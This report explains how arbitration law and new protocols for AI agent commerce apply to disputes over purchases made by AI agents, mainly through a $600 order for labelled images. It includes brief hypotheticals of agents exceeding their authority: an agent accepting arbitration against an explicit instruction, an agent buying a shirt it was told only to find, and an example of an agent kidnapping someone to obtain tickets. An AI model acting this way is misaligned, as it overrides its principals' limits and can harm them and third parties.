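Unlike governments whose cyber agents clash, the buyer in Toronto and the seller in Nairobi can get a common judge by adding an arbitration clause to their contract. Their AI agents could agree on the clause quickly, but it is less clear that this agreement would bind the two firms, or that an arbitrator's award would oblige either of them to pay.

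### From the clause to a judgment

The procedure is easiest to follow when both firms are American. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes a written agreement to arbitrate as enforceable as other contracts. The Act also covers each stage from a refusal to arbitrate to the confirmation of the award, as the headings in Lexmea's *Federal Arbitration Act* show.

Suppose the contract for the labelled images sends disputes to a single arbitrator, and the buyer ignores the seller's request for arbitration. Under section 4 of the Act, the seller can ask a court to order the buyer to take part. If the buyer denies that it agreed to arbitrate, the court settles that point first, with a jury if necessary. In Justia's copy of the text, the court must dismiss the request if there was no written agreement.

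The firms can name an arbitrator in the contract or leave the choice to an institution such as the American Arbitration Association (AAA), which keeps lists of arbitrators and publishes rules for its cases. If their method fails, a court appoints one. Each side then presents its evidence, and the arbitrator can summon witnesses. An in-person hearing would make little sense for a $600 dispute, so the arbitrator would probably read the contract, look at some of the 400 boxes and issue a short award saying whether the buyer owes the money.

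If the buyer refuses to pay, the seller needs a court to enforce the award. The seller has a year to ask the court to confirm it, as long as the contract provides for a court judgment on the award. Once the court confirms the award, the seller can collect as if it had won a lawsuit.

The buyer has three months to ask the court to set the award aside, but it needs one of the grounds in Justia's *9 U.S.C. § 10* (2024). A court may set an award aside if a party obtained it by corruption or fraud, or if the arbitrator was evidently biased, refused to hear important evidence, went beyond the powers the contract gave, or failed to reach a definite decision. An arbitrator's misreading of "defective" is not a ground. A separate section lets a court correct obvious slips, such as an award of $6,000 where the arbitrator plainly meant $600.

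The parties can't add to the list. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Hall Street Associates, L.L.C. v. Mattel, Inc.* (2008), a landlord and a tenant had agreed that a court could also overturn the award for legal errors. The Court held that the grounds in the Act are exclusive, but left open whether state law might allow wider review. A firm that accepts arbitration therefore usually accepts the risk that an arbitrator's honest mistake will stand. That risk is reasonable to take to settle a $600 dispute, but less so when one ruling will govern 26,000 later orders.

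### When the firms are in different countries

The Toronto buyer and the Nairobi seller would rely on the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty with more than 170 member states, including Canada and Kenya. Courts in member states must respect written agreements to arbitrate and enforce awards made in other countries. If an arbitrator in London finds for the seller, the seller can take the award to a court in Ontario. The court may refuse to enforce it only on one of seven grounds, which do not include disagreeing with how the arbitrator read "defective".

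| Ground for refusal | What it might mean for the labelled images |
|---|---|
| A party lacked legal capacity, or the agreement to arbitrate was invalid | The buyer's agent had no power to accept the clause |
| The loser had no proper notice or could not present its case | Notice went only to an AI agent that the buyer had already deleted |
| The award decides something outside the agreement | The arbitrator also ruled on an unrelated service the buyer rents |
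| The tribunal or procedure was not the one agreed | The clause promised three arbitrators and only one decided |
| The award is not yet binding, or a court where it was made has set it aside | An English court has already annulled it |
| Local law does not allow arbitration of the subject | The award declares somebody guilty of a crime |
| Enforcement would violate public policy | The seller bribed the arbitrator |

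The losing party has to prove any of the first five grounds, while a court can raise the last two itself. An invalid agreement is the ground most likely to cause trouble for AI agents. The Convention also requires a written agreement, which it describes as either signed or contained in "an exchange of letters or telegrams". In 2006 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) recommended that courts not treat these as the only acceptable forms. Messages between two AI agents can probably qualify if someone saves them.

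### What changes when software accepts the clause?

An employee who accepts a supplier's terms is legally an agent, and she binds her firm if she has the authority. Software doesn't have this status. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents* (Seng and Tan, 2021) cites the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, which says that a computer cannot be an agent because it is not a person.

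They argue that software can bind its user anyway. In one of the *Restatement*'s examples, a man trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop that bills him later. A dog cannot be an agent, but the man has to pay because he is buying the beer through the dog. In the same way, a firm that uses software to buy images is buying them itself. Courts had reached similar results with vending machines and car park ticket machines long before AI agents existed.

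The same is true under American statutes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. West Virginia's version, *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, provides that two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. So the buyer cannot escape the arbitration clause merely because no human saw it. But that section leaves the contract's terms to other law, so it does not guarantee that the clause is one of them.

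The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted by the commission in July 2024, has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid just because no person reviewed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to whoever used the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. A surprising result does not change the attribution. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) suggests considering who deployed the system, controlled its settings and benefited from the action. The guide adds that Article 7 does not displace the law of agency.

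*EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the European Commission was considering whether to adopt the Model Law or issue voluntary contract terms. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of such terms for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them.

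Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* noted in October 2025 that courts had yet to apply agency law to autonomous AI systems. A useful older case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which Singapore's Court of Appeal decided in 2020. A fault on a trading platform led B2C2's software to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and the platform reversed the trades. The court held that the contracts stood. Because the software itself could not know of a mistake, the court asked whether the programmer had known of one when he wrote it. That test worked for a program that followed fixed rules, but the programmer of a modern AI agent may never have thought about labelled images.

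### Three versions of the same purchase

Suppose the buyer told its agent to spend up to $1,000 and to accept suppliers' usual terms, including arbitration. If the agent accepts the seller's arbitration clause, the buyer has almost no argument against it. Mentioning arbitration expressly is sensible because some countries, such as the United Arab Emirates, require an agent to have specific authority to agree to it. A general instruction to buy images might not be enough there.

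Suppose the buyer told its agent never to agree to arbitration, but the agent agreed anyway to get a lower price. If an employee had done this, a court would ask whether the buyer's own conduct had given the seller good reason to think she had authority. A firm that sends an employee to buy things and keeps the limits on her authority secret is usually bound. Seng and Tan's approach has much the same result, because under it a firm bears the risk of the tools it uses.

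Under Article 8 of the Model Law, which countries may leave out, the seller cannot rely on the agent's acceptance if the buyer could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. According to UNCITRAL's guide, this can remove a single term and leave the rest of the contract in place. An ordinary arbitration clause is unsurprising, so a secret instruction would rarely help the buyer. The buyer would be in a much better position if its agent had told the seller's agent about the instruction when negotiations began.

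A good reason to make this escape narrow is that if the buyer escapes, the seller may have nobody to claim against. When an employee exceeds her authority and her firm is not bound, the other side can usually claim compensation from her, because the law treats her as having promised that she had authority. Seng and Tan point out that software cannot make such a promise.

The buyer can also bind itself later by ratifying the contract, which means approving it after the fact. A court may find that the buyer has done this if it learns what the agent accepted and then uses the images. Forkast's *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* describes a paper by the AAA's president, Bridget McCormack, and the legal scholar David Hoffman, who think ratification could bind firms even when their agents ignored their limits. A firm normally has to ratify the whole deal or none of it, so the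 buyer could not keep the images and reject only the arbitration clause.

A court would normally decide whether the buyer had agreed, because the arbitrator's power depends on that agreement. *How Powerful is One Click of a Mouse?* (Murphy, 2026) describes a Californian case in which Michael Marcus, an officer of a campaign group, bought seaweed snacks and canned sardines on Walmart's website. He accepted an arbitration clause by clicking "Place Order". The group then sued Walmart on the state's behalf for failing to warn customers about chemicals. Walmart wanted an arbitrator to decide whether the clause covered the suit. The appeal court refused, because the state had never agreed to arbitrate and Marcus was not its agent. The court did not decide whether his click had bound the group.

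Perhaps most often, the buyer will have given no instruction about arbitration, and its agent will have accepted terms that nobody at the firm had seen. People often accept terms without reading them, and Walmart's run to nearly 13,000 words. Courts regularly enforce unread terms, but American law requires that the customer had reasonably conspicuous notice of them and did something that clearly showed agreement.

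Several rulings in 2026 show how much depends on the design of a web page:

- In *Wilkins v. Cruise*, a Californian appeal court sent a case to arbitration because an app had given clear notice of its terms. Liebert Cassidy Whitmore's *California Court Enforces Online Arbitration Agreement Where App Gave Users Clear Notice* warns that an organisation may be bound by terms its representative never read.
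- In *Wong v. LaserAway*, a customer had clicked a button labelled "GET MORE INFO". The National Law Review reports that the court did not accept this as agreement to arbitrate.
- In *Alba v. Harbor Freight*, according to Goldman, in *When You Reject Cookies, You Might Be Agreeing to Arbitration*, a court ordered arbitration for a customer who had used the site's cookie banner.
- Musk's company xAI could not enforce a clause on where customers must sue, because the notice was hard to see, as the title of PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* puts it.

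All four cases involved people. An AI agent that reads a page's code can read pale grey text as easily as black, while its principal sees neither. Almost any published term will count if courts ask what the software received, but almost none will if they ask what the principal saw. Patel (2026) argues in *Contracting By Agent* that principals who never had a realistic chance to review the terms have a stronger claim that the process was unfair. That seems right for a household, but the argument is weaker for a firm that used software to buy images so that nobody would have to read the contracts.

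Patel also notes that a single purchase can involve several sets of terms. The seller's terms might name an arbitrator in London while the marketplace's terms name a court in Texas. Someone then has to show which terms the agent accepted, so both firms should keep a copy. In *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, the American Arbitration Association explains that it wants agents to retrieve terms in a recordable form before they pay.

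### Ball's proposal

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, thinks nobody can design a complete set of rules for AI agents in advance. In *A Legal Framework for AI Agents*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he proposes that judges adapt the existing law of agency case by case. Users would be responsible for what their AI agents do, including crimes the agents commit on their behalf, unless an agent "wildly violates" the scope of its task. The developer's user agreement, its standing instructions to the model and the user's own requests would define that scope.

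Ball's example is a request to book a flight. An agent that buys a ticket from the wrong airline has probably made a mistake the user must answer for. An agent that kidnaps the son of an airline's chief executive and demands tickets has gone far outside its task. A special arbitration system, perhaps using AI, could decide the cases in between, with a right to appeal to the ordinary courts. Ball also considers sending these cases straight to the ordinary courts, and he leaves the design of a special system for later work.

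*Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper, objects that agency law assumes one principal and one loyal agent, whereas developers, hosting companies and users all steer an AI system. Kolt (2026) doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on systems that make opaque decisions very quickly. Ball can partly answer both objections because he treats AI systems as tools, so a court can order a developer to pay without expecting the model to be loyal or fear punishment. But he still has to divide the loss between the developer and the user, and he mostly says that the division depends on the circumstances.

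A bigger problem is that the seller of the images cannot see the buyer's or the developer's instructions, so it cannot know when an agent has gone beyond its permitted scope. If the exception applied against the seller, the seller would bear a risk it could not check. It would be fairer to apply the exception only to whether the buyer can recover its loss from the developer, and to hold the buyer to the contract unless the seller had reason to know of the limit.

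Of the two venues Ball proposes, a special court looks better than an arbitration system. Judges can develop the law case by case because they publish their reasons and later judges follow them. Arbitrators usually decide in private and do not bind one another, so Ball's arbitration system would have to publish its decisions to develop the law in the same way. If its authority came from an ordinary arbitration agreement, *Hall Street* would also prevent a full appeal to a federal court under the Act. Legislation could provide for both published decisions and a full appeal, but a special court could also hear cases involving people who never agreed to use it.

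### Clauses imposed on consumers

A person buying sardines online cannot bargain over who will judge a dispute with the shop, as two firms could. Critics of consumer arbitration object that the company writes the clause, usually chooses the arbitration institution, and often forbids class actions. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that companies providing AI agents often impose such clauses on their own users, so a user could be bound to arbitrate with both the shop and the agent's provider.

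The ban on class actions matters more with AI agents because the same fault can recur many times. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) predicts lawsuits over errors repeated across thousands or even millions of transactions. If a faulty agent overcharges 50,000 people by $12 each, the total is $600,000, but hardly anyone will bring an individual case to recover $12.

Arbitration clauses can also cover more than a customer might expect. When a customer sued over an incident at a Disney resort, Disney asked for arbitration, citing the terms of a month's free trial of its streaming service. It later withdrew the request. DLA Piper's *California narrows dispute resolution clauses in consumer-use agreements* (2026) explains that the case prompted a California law, in force since January 2026, that limits such clauses to disputes about the contract that contains them.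 Orrick's *District court orders arbitration in cryptocurrency ATM scam dispute* (2026) describes the case of a retired man whom scammers persuaded to deposit thousands of dollars in cryptocurrency machines. A district court ordered him to take his claims against the machines' operator to arbitration.

Defenders reply that arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, that many clauses still allow claims in small claims courts, and that class actions can pay lawyers more than they pay any customer. An AI agent also weakens the complaint that nobody reads the terms, because it can read all 13,000 words, compare shops and refuse a clause its user dislikes. But this helps only if some shops offer better terms and the agent's provider has no reason to prefer a particular shop.

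Low cost is a good reason to offer consumers arbitration, but it doesn't justify making them give up the courts before they know what the dispute will be. European Union law generally does not hold consumers to such advance agreements. A customer with a $12 claim could still choose arbitration after the overcharge if it was cheaper.

### What arbitration cannot reach

Like the diamond club's arbitrators, an arbitrator the two firms chose has no power over outsiders. A photographer who finds 50 of her pictures among the labelled images, used without her permission, can sue both firms whatever their contract says.

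Private arbitration also leaves public authorities free to act. An arbitrator can order a seller to repay money it obtained by fraud, but cannot convict anyone of fraud or prevent a prosecution. Even if OpenAI and Hugging Face had agreed to arbitrate all their disputes, California could still have sued OpenAI over the break-in. Some private claims also serve the public. In *Khan v. Coinbase*, according to Justia's summary, a customer asked a California court to stop the company's allegedly unfair practices towards everyone. The appeal court agreed that Coinbase could not use its user agreement to force that request into arbitration.

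Some accidents can go to arbitration under a contract, since many arbitration clauses cover negligence as well as breach. But if the seller's agent floods a hospital's booking system with requests while looking for photographs, the hospital has no contract with anyone involved. It could agree to arbitrate afterward, perhaps to save money, but it doesn't have to. Otherwise it must find someone to sue. A specialist in accident law told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that the legal system assumes a wrongdoer who is a person or a corporation and who answers to a court. If nobody can trace the agent to such a person or corporation, the hospital has no one to arbitrate with or sue.

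## What dispute systems have been proposed or built for AI agents?

Unlike the hospital, which had no contract with anyone it could sue, the buyer and seller of the labelled images have a contract. But it is little help if they can't prove which terms their agents accepted, or if every available arbitrator costs more than $600. Since 2025, companies have proposed several systems to address these problems. The system with the most prominent supporters records the terms and leaves existing institutions to judge disputes. More ambitious designs would have AI arbitrators decide within hours and pay the winner automatically. Most of these designs are still drafts or plans, and no figures appear to have been published for any of them on disputes between different firms' agents.

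### What payment records can prove

In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the user's account, the payment service has a record of the charge, and the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy. All three records can be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction. The retailer may have accepted a permission that the user gave weeks earlier and that still allows purchases.

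Google designed its Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, to produce better evidence through signed records called mandates. An intent mandate records what the user asked for, a cart mandate records the goods and the price, and a payment mandate records the authority to pay. If a retailer could check a signed instruction that the agent was only to search, it could refuse the sale, and a judge could later see who had ignored the instruction. Luitel argues that this works only if the records link the user's account to the particular agent and task, and if software checks the limits before each action. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would make some agents keep real-time records, but according to Luitel it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved.

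Mandates would do little to settle the dispute over the images, because both firms already accept that the buyer's agent had authority to place the order, and signing a document that contains the word "defective" does not define the word. AP2 also leaves dispute resolution to others, as the Legal Context Protocol's overview of payment systems notes.

### The Legal Context Protocol

The American Arbitration Association and Integra Ledger, a technology company, launched the Legal Context Protocol on 24 June 2026. It is a free standard for publishing the terms of a sale where software can find them. The seller puts a file at a fixed address on its website. The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires only that the file link to a downloadable copy of the terms.

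The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A*, part of a preview released before the launch, describes how one buyer's agent would act at each of the standard's four levels. At the first level, the agent reads the terms, keeps a copy and pays. The appendix treats these steps as implied acceptance, but an American court might not, so a seller that wants a binding arbitration clause should require more.

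At the second level, the seller also publishes a fingerprint of the terms, a long number computed from the document that changes if even one character is altered. Before paying, the agent computes the fingerprint itself and checks that it matches the published one. In the American Arbitration Association's description, the fingerprint then goes into the payment record, and each side keeps its own copy of the terms. Either side could later use the recorded fingerprint to check a copy the other produced. If the seller produced a contract allowing 10% defective labels, for example, the buyer could show that its fingerprint did not match.

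At the third level the buyer signs the terms, and at the fourth the seller's file also names a way to resolve disputes.

The buyer decides whether a person has to approve the purchase. In the appendix, the buyer's policy lets its agent sign commitments of up to $10,000 alone, so a $25,000 commitment goes to a person, who reads the terms and approves them. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) reports that the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until somebody signs off, while the Association says it does not slow or block a deal. Both can be true if the buyer's own software halts the purchase. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3* recommends human review above a threshold but lets the buyer set it.

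The $10,000 limit would let the $600 order go through without human involvement. It would also let through all 26,000 such orders that an agent could place in ninety days, at a total cost of $15.6 million. A sensible buyer would also cap total spending, as the buyer in the appendix does by limiting recurring plans to $5,000 a month.

Human review also does little good if the agent shows its reviewer a summary that omits the arbitration clause and then signs the full document. The Legal Context Protocol therefore requires the document shown to the reviewer to match the one the agent signs byte for byte. This prevents a mismatch in the record, but a busy manager given 13,000 words will probably still ask for a summary.

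At *Level 4* of the Legal Context Protocol, a seller can name a set of arbitration rules, a place and a contact for filing disputes. The level also adds a fingerprint for the arbitration clause and an optional link through which software can file a claim. Before buying, the agent checks the named forum against a list of forums its principal accepts. The list in the appendix includes the rules of the Association and two competitors, the International Chamber of Commerce and JAMS. If the firms later disagree about the boxes, the buyer sends its claim and records to the named forum. The case then proceeds as an ordinary arbitration, and the protocol has no further role.

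The Association helps run the standard, and Integra Ledger's own software sends disputes to the Association, according to the Legal Context Protocol's documentation. The Association therefore has a commercial interest in the standard. But sellers can name any forum, and the founders plan to hand control of the standard to a neutral foundation.

The protocol also doesn't make arbitration cheaper. According to its own guidance for the fourth level, resolving disputes afterwards is uneconomic for frequent, low-value purchases. The suggested alternative is for a trusted intermediary to compare what the seller promised with what it delivered, before or around the time of payment. Like an escrow holder, the intermediary would still have to decide what "defective" means.

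Cejvan (2026), in *AAA® and Industry Leaders Launch Legal Protocol for Agentic Commerce*, reproduces the protocol's launch announcement, which names 17 founding contributors, including Google, IBM, the retailer Wayfair and several blockchain organisations. The announcement cites a forecast that AI agents will handle more than $15 trillion of business purchases by 2028, but gives no figures for use of the protocol. Any firm with a website can adopt it today, but contributors need not have done so. The number of sellers that publish the file and the number of disputes that have depended on it would be better measures of support, but the founders do not seem to have released either.

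### A design that includes the judge

*ADRP* (Stone, 2026) goes further and describes a complete procedure, the Agent Dispute Resolution Protocol. It is an internet draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The Task Force has not adopted it. Stone's company, SwarmSync.AI, would run an important part of the system.

Stone notes that a signed log can prove what an agent did, but not that the customer got what it ordered. The draft therefore separates disputes that code can settle from disputes about meaning. Code can detect that somebody altered the log, or that an agent acted after its permission expired or broke a limit written in exact terms, so these disputes never go to an arbitrator. An arbitrator always handles complaints that the goods are poor, the order was unclear or the result is useless for the buyer's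 purpose.

An order can include checks that a program runs at delivery. For the labelled images, the program could confirm that there are 10,000 files and that each has a box and a word. It could also measure how much of an object each box cuts off, but only after somebody has decided where the object ends, which was the difficulty with the half-hidden dog. The firms can instead mark a requirement as needing human review. Disputes about that requirement go to arbitration, as do all disputes under an order with no checks.

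The share of disputes that code would settle depends on how well people write their orders, and Stone warns against promising more than 90%. The draft grew out of a brainstorming session with nine software agents. Two of them dissented, estimating the chance that a typical order would have good enough checks at 35–45% and 25%. Those are guesses, and the draft requires a 90-day trial before general release to replace them with measurements.

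The principal agrees to all this by signing an arbitration mandate, which Stone adds to the three AP2 mandates, before the agent starts trading. The mandate specifies the list of arbitrators, the governing law, the fees and what happens if the arbitrators miss a deadline. A principal can replace its mandate later, but the old one still governs deals already under way.

This improves on a clause that an agent accepts unsupervised, because the firm itself has signed. The buyer should find it harder to argue that its agent had no authority to accept arbitration. Stone does not promise that courts will enforce the mandate, and tells firms to get a legal opinion.

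Only principals have standing, meaning the right to bring a claim before a judge or arbitrator. An agent that notices a problem can flag it to its principal, who then decides whether to file a dispute and pay the fee. Stone's reason is that software is not a party in law, but the rule also prevents an agent that misreads a contract from starting hundreds of cases overnight.

A principal may let a delegate file on its behalf. Stone's examples of delegates are a part-time general counsel and a compliance team. If a firm could appoint another AI agent as its delegate, the rule would restrain very little.

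### The $600 order under Stone's rules

The first version of the protocol covers only trade between American businesses, so the buyer in Toronto and the seller in Nairobi could not use it. Two firms in Ohio could. Suppose the $600 is in escrow with a payment company, and the seller has just delivered the images. For a purchase of up to $1,000, the dispute would go like this:

1. The buyer's agent counts 8% of the labels as defective and sends its principal a flag.
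2. The buyer has 72 hours to file a dispute and pay a fee of 10% of the price, or $60. If it does nothing, the seller gets the $600.
3. A random draw assigns AI arbitrators from SwarmSync's list, and both firms submit evidence.
4. The panel has four hours to rule. It can release the money to the seller, refund the buyer or split the $600.
5. Either firm can appeal within 12 hours by paying $90. Five new arbitrators hear the appeal, four of them must agree, and their ruling is final.
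6. Software turns the signed ruling into an instruction to whoever holds the escrow.

The whole case could finish within the seven-day escrow, whereas a lawsuit might take three months. But the speed also means that if the agent sends its flag on a Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Tuesday, the buyer loses without a hearing.

The limit on evidence is also tight for this kind of dispute. The firms may submit 10 megabytes in at most 20 files. To show the panel all 400 disputed boxes, the buyer would have to keep each picture to about 25 kilobytes and combine the pictures into a few files. Pictures that small may be good enough to show a cropped bicycle, but in larger disputes the parties would have to argue from samples.

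The filing fee deters only very weak claims. A buyer that wins gets its $60 fee back, while one that loses forfeits half the fee if it brought new evidence and all of it if the claim was frivolous. A buyer that thinks it has a 10% chance of a full refund would still file, ignoring the time it spends on the case, because its average gain is $60 and its average loss is at most $54. It would probably also keep a copy of the images, because the ruling only moves money.

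Stone also limits each principal's disputes to 0.5% of its transactions over the previous 30 days. A principal whose agent orders every five minutes could file about 43 disputes a month. Taken literally, the limit would stop a firm with fewer than 200 transactions in those 30 days from filing any, which is presumably a mistake.

Very small purchases remain a problem. If the seller sold the images singly at six cents each, the buyer would have to pay at least $1 to dispute each one, so it would need to put up at least $800 in fees to recover $48 for 800 bad labels. The draft has no procedure for combining such claims, and it allows no disputes over purchases in its lowest tier.

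### What the signed ruling does

A ruling under the protocol is a signed digital record containing the decision, a fingerprint of the reasons, and a reference to the log of what the agent did. The ruling overrides the log when the escrow is paid but leaves the log unchanged, so a later reader can see both. Anyone with the file can check that an authorised arbitrator signed it and work out the same payment from it. This check can expose a forged ruling, but it can't show whether the panel interpreted "defective" correctly.

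Stone's panel can only divide money already in escrow, here $600, so it cannot order repairs. A human arbitrator could suggest that the seller redraw 300 boxes for $18, or order this if the contract allowed it.

In Stone's example of how a division might work, a firm tells its agent to book a $250 hotel room in Portland without saying whether it means Oregon or Maine, and the agent picks the wrong one. The panel blames the unclear order for part of the loss and returns $175 to the firm and gives $75 to the hotel's side. The firm also loses half of its $25 filing fee.

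That result looks unfair to the hotel, which offered a room in a particular city and got a booking for it. Under ordinary contract law, a firm that uses software to book a room usually bears the risk of the software's mistake, unless the hotel had reason to notice it. The mandate names a governing law, so a panel that applied that law might well give the hotel more. But the example suggests that AI panels could divide losses by a rough sense of fairness, like the diamond arbitrators who had a reputation for splitting the difference.

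The protocol also has an advantage over most private arbitration because it keeps every ruling in an index and requires later arbitrators to follow earlier rulings on similar orders or explain why a case is different. A ruling on cropped boxes could therefore guide other firms' orders as well as the parties' own. Proper tools for searching the index are not due until the second version.

### Missed deadlines and the company behind the list

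The draft has two different rules for what happens if the panel misses its four-hour deadline. In the table of time limits, the buyer gets a refund by default. In a separate section, each mandate must state a consequence, and the recommended one is to hold the money and assign another panel.

The difference matters to the seller because, with automatic refunds, a buyer with a weak case would profit from any delay, ending up with both the images and the $600. The buyer could try to cause a delay by flooding the arbitrators with requests. Stone uses this argument to support holding the money, so the recommendation is probably the intended rule and the table a leftover. A firm using the protocol should write the recommended option into its mandate and check that the other side has done the same. The draft has no rule for cases where the buyer's mandate specifies refund and the seller's specifies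 release.

SwarmSync decides who is on the list of arbitrators. The random draw prevents either firm from picking a friendly panel, but it doesn't help if most of the arbitrators on the list are, say, copies of one model. Stone acknowledges that a single operator could dominate the list, and hopes to move to a more decentralised list later.

The panel could also have a financial incentive to rule against the buyer. The arbitrators would earn 2% of the price, or $12 on a $600 order, from the losing side's escrow, whoever wins. (If the buyer loses, the only money in escrow is the $600 due to the seller, and the draft leaves unclear who then bears the $12.) But forfeited filing fees may also help fund the arbitrators, and a buyer forfeits the fee only when the claim at least partly fails, so rejecting the claim could bring in up to $60. It would be easy to remove this incentive by spending forfeited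 fees on something else, such as the public collection of data on disputes that Stone also mentions.

### Other designs

Kotecha's *Agentic Dispute Protocol* (2025) proposed a standard set of messages for filing and deciding disputes eleven months before Stone's draft. In October 2026 the head of Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, described a plan to judge disputed work on the company's Arc blockchain, according to EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes*. Blockchain juries are the other main approach. The Internet Court (2026) uses AI models as jurors, while Kleros (2026) runs an older system in which people who hold its digital token decide cases.

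| System | Who decides | What counts as evidence | What a ruling can do | Does it run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Dispute Protocol | AI or human arbitrators, or both | Signed and dated logs, contracts, messages, payment records and expert reports | Award damages, which a program may collect | Its author reports one service in production |
| Circle's plan for Arc | AI jurors or arbitrators alongside human ones | Not announced | Decide whether to release payment | No |
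| Internet Court | AI models | Whatever the parties' agreement allows | Find for either side or for neither | On a test network in March 2026; launched in July |
| Kleros | Human jurors drawn at random | Files and statements from the parties | Direct money held in its escrow | Yes |

Kotecha's protocol differs from Stone's mainly in who may start a case. The claimant's agent files the dispute itself, and the other side's agent answers it. The parties choose the kind of procedure in advance, from mediation to binding arbitration. In the standard example, a customer claims $5,000 because a service promised to respond within 200 milliseconds and did not. Such a case suits software well, because an expert, human or not, can read the response times in the logs and apply a formula from the contract. A dispute over what counts as "defective" would need the fuller kind of arbitration, which the draft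 says would rest on the "Federal Dispute Act". No such act exists, and Kotecha presumably means the Federal Arbitration Act.

If the other side does not answer, the service may rule for the claimant by default. This is normal in arbitration, but it is risky when the notice goes to an agent. If the buyer has since deleted that agent, a court may refuse to enforce the award for lack of proper notice. Sending a copy of the notice to a person at the buyer's firm would avoid this.

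Each award is issued as a data file for software and a signed document for people, which could help if the winner later had to go to court. Kotecha describes the service run by Consulate, the company behind the draft, as the protocol's "first production deployment". The draft gives no count of real cases. Its sample list of arbitrators includes a GPT-4 system with 15,420 completed cases, but that entry only illustrates the format. The draft was due to expire in April 2026 unless Kotecha renewed it.

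Circle has said less about its plan. Its chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, described a process for disputes that arise when a person or an agent hires another agent. It would examine the disputed work and then decide about payment. He also mentioned staking, in which participants put up money that they can lose. He did not explain when a human arbitrator would take over from an AI one, or who would choose either. The Arc network is running, but EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace* reports that in November the company still described its planned services for agents, including identity checks and records of their activity, as work in progress. Circle is also a founding contributor to the Legal Context Protocol, so it may combine that protocol with its own process.

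### Juries on a blockchain

The Internet Court has the most corporate backing of the systems that would have AI models decide cases. The GenLayer Foundation and 26 other companies, including the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, launched it on 10 July (The Sociable, *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes*, 2026). They want to combine payment, escrow and dispute resolution in one open standard. Albert Castellana, who runs GenLayer Labs, expects disputes between agents to arise faster than any court could handle them, according to Unchained's *How GenLayer Is Building a Court System for Disputes Between AI Agents*.

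In the version on the test network, two agents wrote down a statement to be judged, guidelines for judging it and the evidence each side might use. For the images, the statement could be "at most 5% of the labels are defective". If both agents later agreed on the answer, the case ended. Otherwise an AI jury found for one side or declared the matter undetermined. The firms could use the guidelines to say whether cropped boxes count as defective. If they didn't, an honest jury might well choose "undetermined", and the dispute would remain unresolved. A software directory had recorded four installations of the tool by March.

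GenLayer, the network behind the court, begins with five validators, which are computers run by different operators. Each consults a language model its operator chose and votes. *AI-Powered Court System Is Coming to Crypto With GenLayer* explains that a dissatisfied party can appeal to 11 validators, then to 23, 47, 95 and so on. The same article traces the idea to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If each juror has a 60% chance of being right and their errors are independent, a majority of five will be right 68% of the time and a majority of 11 about 75%.

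The theorem is correct, but its assumptions may not hold here. Ninety-five validators that all consult the same few models will tend to make the same mistakes, so the extra votes improve accuracy less than calculated. If jurors are wrong more often than not about some kind of contract, a larger jury is more likely to reach the wrong result.

Kleros instead relies on human jurors, who stake tokens for a chance to be drawn at random for each case. Chainscore Labs' *The Future of Legal Disputes Arbitration on the Blockchain* says jurors earn fees for "correct" rulings. A vote counts as correct if it agrees with the majority, because Kleros has no other measure of who was right. Jurors therefore have a reason to read the evidence if they expect the others to, but also a reason to pick the interpretation most people would find obvious, even when a specialist would reject it. For example, a jury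 of token holders might not know that a box has to reach the edge of the object to be useful for training.

Kleros has the longest record of these systems, but the number of cases it has handled is uncertain. Chainscore Labs gives a total above 8,000 on one page and quite different totals on others. The cases come from many fields and are mostly between people. Kleros's escrow has accepted the dollar stablecoins USDC and USDT since February 2026, so two agents that trade in USDC could already use it. In its May development update, Kleros announced a set of instructions for AI agents on how to use the system. An agent could therefore take a $600 disagreement to a human jury today, if both firms had agreed to that and put the money in escrow before the seller delivered the images.

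## Who can enforce a ruling, and what if an AI agent will not comply?

If the $600 is already in escrow when a jury decides who should have it, the winner can be paid without the loser's cooperation. Enforcement is easy when someone other than the loser controls what is at stake, harder when the loser controls it, and perhaps impossible when the loser is strong enough to take back what others hold.

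| Means | Who acts | How fast | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order against the principal | A court, then its officers or a bank | Weeks to years | Whatever the principal owns within the court's reach | Principals who are unknown, abroad or broke |
| Escrow | The escrow holder, or its software | Minutes after the ruling | The price | Losses beyond the price |
| Forfeited deposit | Whoever holds the deposit | Minutes after the ruling | The deposit | Gains and harm larger than the deposit |
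| Reversal of a card payment | The customer's bank, under the card network's rules | Sometimes a temporary credit within days, but weeks or months for a final result | The payment | Other kinds of payment, and losses beyond the price |
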